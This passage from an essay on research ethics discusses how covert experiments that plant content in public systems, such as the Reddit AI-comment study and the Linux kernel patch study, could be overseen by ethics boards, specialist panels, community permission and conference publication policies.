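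The people who run a public information system have an advantage over every other reviewer, because their rules cover anyone who uses it. A forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments applies to professors and marketing firms alike. But the people in charge usually find out late. Reddit and the Linux kernel's maintainers both imposed bans only after the researchers had finished posting.

Organisers can manage an experiment better if they know about it, and they sometimes run their own. NeurIPS runs randomized experiments on its peer review process to find out how well it works. An institutional review board approves each one, and the organisers describe them in blog posts and, where relevant, on consent forms. Suppose a company wanted to learn whether reviewers could recognize a paper written entirely by AI. It could submit some under invented names and announce the results afterwards, or ask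 the organisers to include the test in a program like this one. If it asked, the organisers would know which papers to withdraw and could limit how many hours reviewers spent on them.

A company might have a reason not to ask if it suspects the conference of hiding poor reviewing, but not if it only wants to advertise its AI system.

### Giving ethics boards a wider remit

The simplest reform would be to have existing boards apply the test of human-harming potential. Boards already have members, procedures and, in some countries, legal authority. Unlike conferences, they can also oversee a study while it is running. *The Menlo Report* notes that boards must review approved studies of more than minimal risk at least once a year and can halt a study if something goes badly wrong.

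The first objection to review by ethics boards is that they lack the technical expertise. Michael Oakes had led ethics boards at the University of Minnesota and elsewhere for 20 years and was about to become the university's interim vice-president for research. He told Times Higher Education (*Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*, 2021) that applying the boards' procedures to computer science experiments was misguided, and that the university department should oversee them instead. He had a point about expertise, since a board that knows little about the Linux kernel cannot judge whether a five-line patch is dangerous. But he also observed that the distinction between a social network of people and a network of computers had become less clear, which is a reason to involve people who understand research on human beings.

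Another objection is that boards can make researchers less careful. *Looking Beyond the IRB*, a Bioethics Today editorial on a proposal to have boards consider harms to groups, argues that researchers are the main safeguard because only they are present at every stage. If the board is responsible for ethics, investigators may stop thinking about it, a worry Desposato shares. This is a reason not to rely on boards alone, but boards can still be told to consider harm to bystanders. The Minnesota researchers did think about ethics on their own, and still misjudged who would bear the burden.

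A third worry is bureaucracy. In *The bureaucratization of ethical integrity*, Shore (2024) lists alternatives to the usual university committee, such as smaller committees within each faculty or committees made up mostly of people who know social research methods. He notes that specialists might lack diverse perspectives. A committee of persuasion researchers, for example, might assume that persuasion needs studying and give little weight to forum members who would prefer to be left alone.

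Boards with a wider remit would also have to monitor studies after approving them. i2Insights (2026), a blog on research methods, raises the question of what would happen if boards had broader mandates together with standard exemptions, compulsory training and monitoring throughout a project. Monitoring might have caught the Zurich researchers' late change of method. Exemptions matter too, because a board that has to review every study of a website will have less time for the few that plant content on one.

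### Specialist boards that review a study before it starts

A team led by Alexandra Dirksen, an information security researcher at TU Braunschweig, has proposed a more ambitious arrangement in *Don't Patch the Researcher, Patch the Game* (2024). Dirksen considers the present reviews of computing research "insufficient and sometimes even arbitrary." The team would connect the ethics boards of different institutions in a federation, which would work as follows:

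1. Researchers send their plan to a central office while they are still designing the study.
2. The office assigns it to a panel at random, after taking into account members' technical specialty, knowledge of the subject and reliability.
3. The panel helps the researchers fix ethical problems in the design.
4. The panel certifies the final plan, and the researchers can show the certificate to funders and conferences.
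5. The federation records some of its decisions in a public database.

Researchers without a local board could use the federation. Random assignment would make it harder for close colleagues to approve one another's work, which is the main risk of the departmental oversight Oakes prefers. A panel that included a kernel developer could have told Wu and Lu that reviewers' time was scarce and asked how maintainers would identify the patches if something went wrong. The federation could also count how many teams planned to use the same forum or preprint server in a given year.

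A public record of an approved covert study could warn the people or companies being studied, so the federation would have to delay publishing it until the experiment was over. The certificate should cover only the plan the panel saw, and lapse if the researchers change it. Otherwise a team could get approval for a mild version of its study and run a harsher one.

The larger difficulty is getting researchers to apply for review. The discontinued advice service suggests that they won't come just because help is available. They would have a reason to apply if conferences refused papers on covert experiments that had no certificate issued before they began, much as Bielefeld's scientists apply for reviews because their funders require them.

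Conferences would have to agree on ethics review, because otherwise a researcher who fails one conference's review can try the next. One interviewee remembered a paper that a leading conference had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted. Interviewees liked the idea of one ethics committee for all four security conferences, rating it 4 on average on a five-point scale, but they doubted that enough people would be available to work across several conferences with tight deadlines.

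### Requiring permission from the community

Oakes disagreed with the kernel's leaders about ethics boards but accepted that his researchers should have asked the leaders for permission. Desposato told Times Higher Education that researchers should ask for permission whenever possible. People who disagree about who should review such research can evidently still agree that someone in the community should be able to refuse it.

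It is harder to decide whose permission is enough. *The Menlo Report* suggests that the owner of a network may sometimes consent on behalf of its users, when it's impractical for researchers to ask each one. The kernel's guidelines are stricter and require agreement from the individual developers, which is more than many developers in Feitelson's survey wanted.

Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues acknowledge that some research would be impossible if everyone had to agree to it. But they consider it undesirable to do risky research without the involvement "or at least awareness" of the organisations it affects. For a covert test of code review, this could mean telling two or three senior maintainers who would not review the patches themselves. These maintainers could stop a bad patch at once, and reviewers who later felt deceived could complain to someone within the project.

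A sensible arrangement would require approval from both the community where the content would be planted and an ethics board or specialist panel. Moderators know what would upset their members, but may not know whether a sample is large enough to answer the question or how a chatbot company collects its training data. They also have little reason to consider people outside the community, such as patients who might read a fake medical paper. A board or panel is better placed to judge those things.

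The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which represents researchers who study technology companies from outside, responded to the Reddit experiment with a statement, *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*. In it, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias called on ethics boards, journal editors and peer reviewers to pay attention to the safety of communities. They considered the experiment unethical partly because it had damaged public trust in science, which also harms other researchers.

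### Refusing to publish

Hantke and colleagues' interviewees generally thought that conferences must be able to reject unethical papers, even if the findings are important. One former program chair argued that if conferences never reject anyone, people willing to act unethically have no incentive to stop. Others wanted conferences to reject papers only as a last resort, after hearing from the authors.

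One junior researcher took the opposite view, arguing that if a paper reveals a serious danger, publishing it rather than rejecting it lets many people besides its authors work on a solution. This argument is stronger for a newly discovered software flaw than for planted content. The Minnesota experiment demonstrated a danger that kernel developers already knew about, and the Zurich results probably wouldn't have helped anyone protect a forum.

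Some conferences have compromised by publishing a controversial paper with a statement about its ethics on the first page. Readers can then learn from the data and see why people objected. Interviewees pointed out that authors often share a version without the statement on a preprint server, and worried that publication would set a precedent whatever the statement said.

Authors can also take a rejected paper to a less prestigious conference. Two interviewees weren't concerned about this, and one said such papers have "basically no impact." One of them hoped that smaller conferences would eventually copy the leading ones. This may be starting to happen. *Ethics and Etiquette*, the ethics policy for the 2027 Financial Cryptography and Data Security conference, takes or adapts its guidelines from those of IEEE's symposium.

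Refusing publication can't deter everyone. Bixonimania got worldwide attention through news reports and a preprint server, and the fake papers were the experiment rather than an account of its results. A company can announce a finding on its own website. Rejection most deters academics who need publications for their careers, and they are also the most likely to have an ethics board already.

### Whether stricter review would stop useful research

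The main objection to all these proposals is that they would burden only honest researchers. USENIX's experience gives it some support. Hantke and colleagues report that when the conference first made ethics sections mandatory, in 2025, it rejected more than 20 percent of papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. A program chair told them that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it." Two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. USENIX dropped the requirement two years later.

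That episode is evidence against making everyone write about ethics, including people who prove theorems about encryption. It is weaker evidence against a requirement that applies only to studies that plant something in a public system. Such studies are rare, the researchers who run them can expect questions about ethics, and a panel would examine the plan rather than a paragraph written after the work was finished. More than half the interviewees also said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their research, so even the unpopular requirement for everyone did some good.

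Critics complain more broadly that ethics boards overreach. In May 2026, the newsletter researchethicsreview (2026) discussed an essay on the subject that was prompted by a statement from the Academic Freedom Alliance. Boards that delay harmless interviews for months give people good reason to distrust proposals for more review. Anyone who wants to extend review to planted content should probably also support faster exemptions for research that only reads public posts or asks volunteers questions.

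Some also fear that strict rules will drive research into companies, which seldom disclose their experiments. Condom-Tibau and colleagues note that platforms do work with academics, but only in a few cases and with researchers the platforms choose.

This fear is reasonable, but companies were running undisclosed experiments long before anyone proposed stricter academic rules, because they own the platforms and have commercial questions to answer. If a panel rejects a professor's study, the professor may be unwilling or unable to take it to Reddit or Google, and might just as easily redesign it with volunteers. Nobody seems to have measured which is more common. A federation of boards could find out by recording what happened to each study it rejected.

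If research did move to companies, weakening the rules for universities would be a poor remedy, because it would expose people to more covert experiments without revealing anything about those that companies already run. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias instead asked regulators and the technology industry to support transparency about experiments on the public. If companies had to disclose their covert experiments after they ended, they would face some of the same questions as universities, and researchers would have less reason to move studies there.
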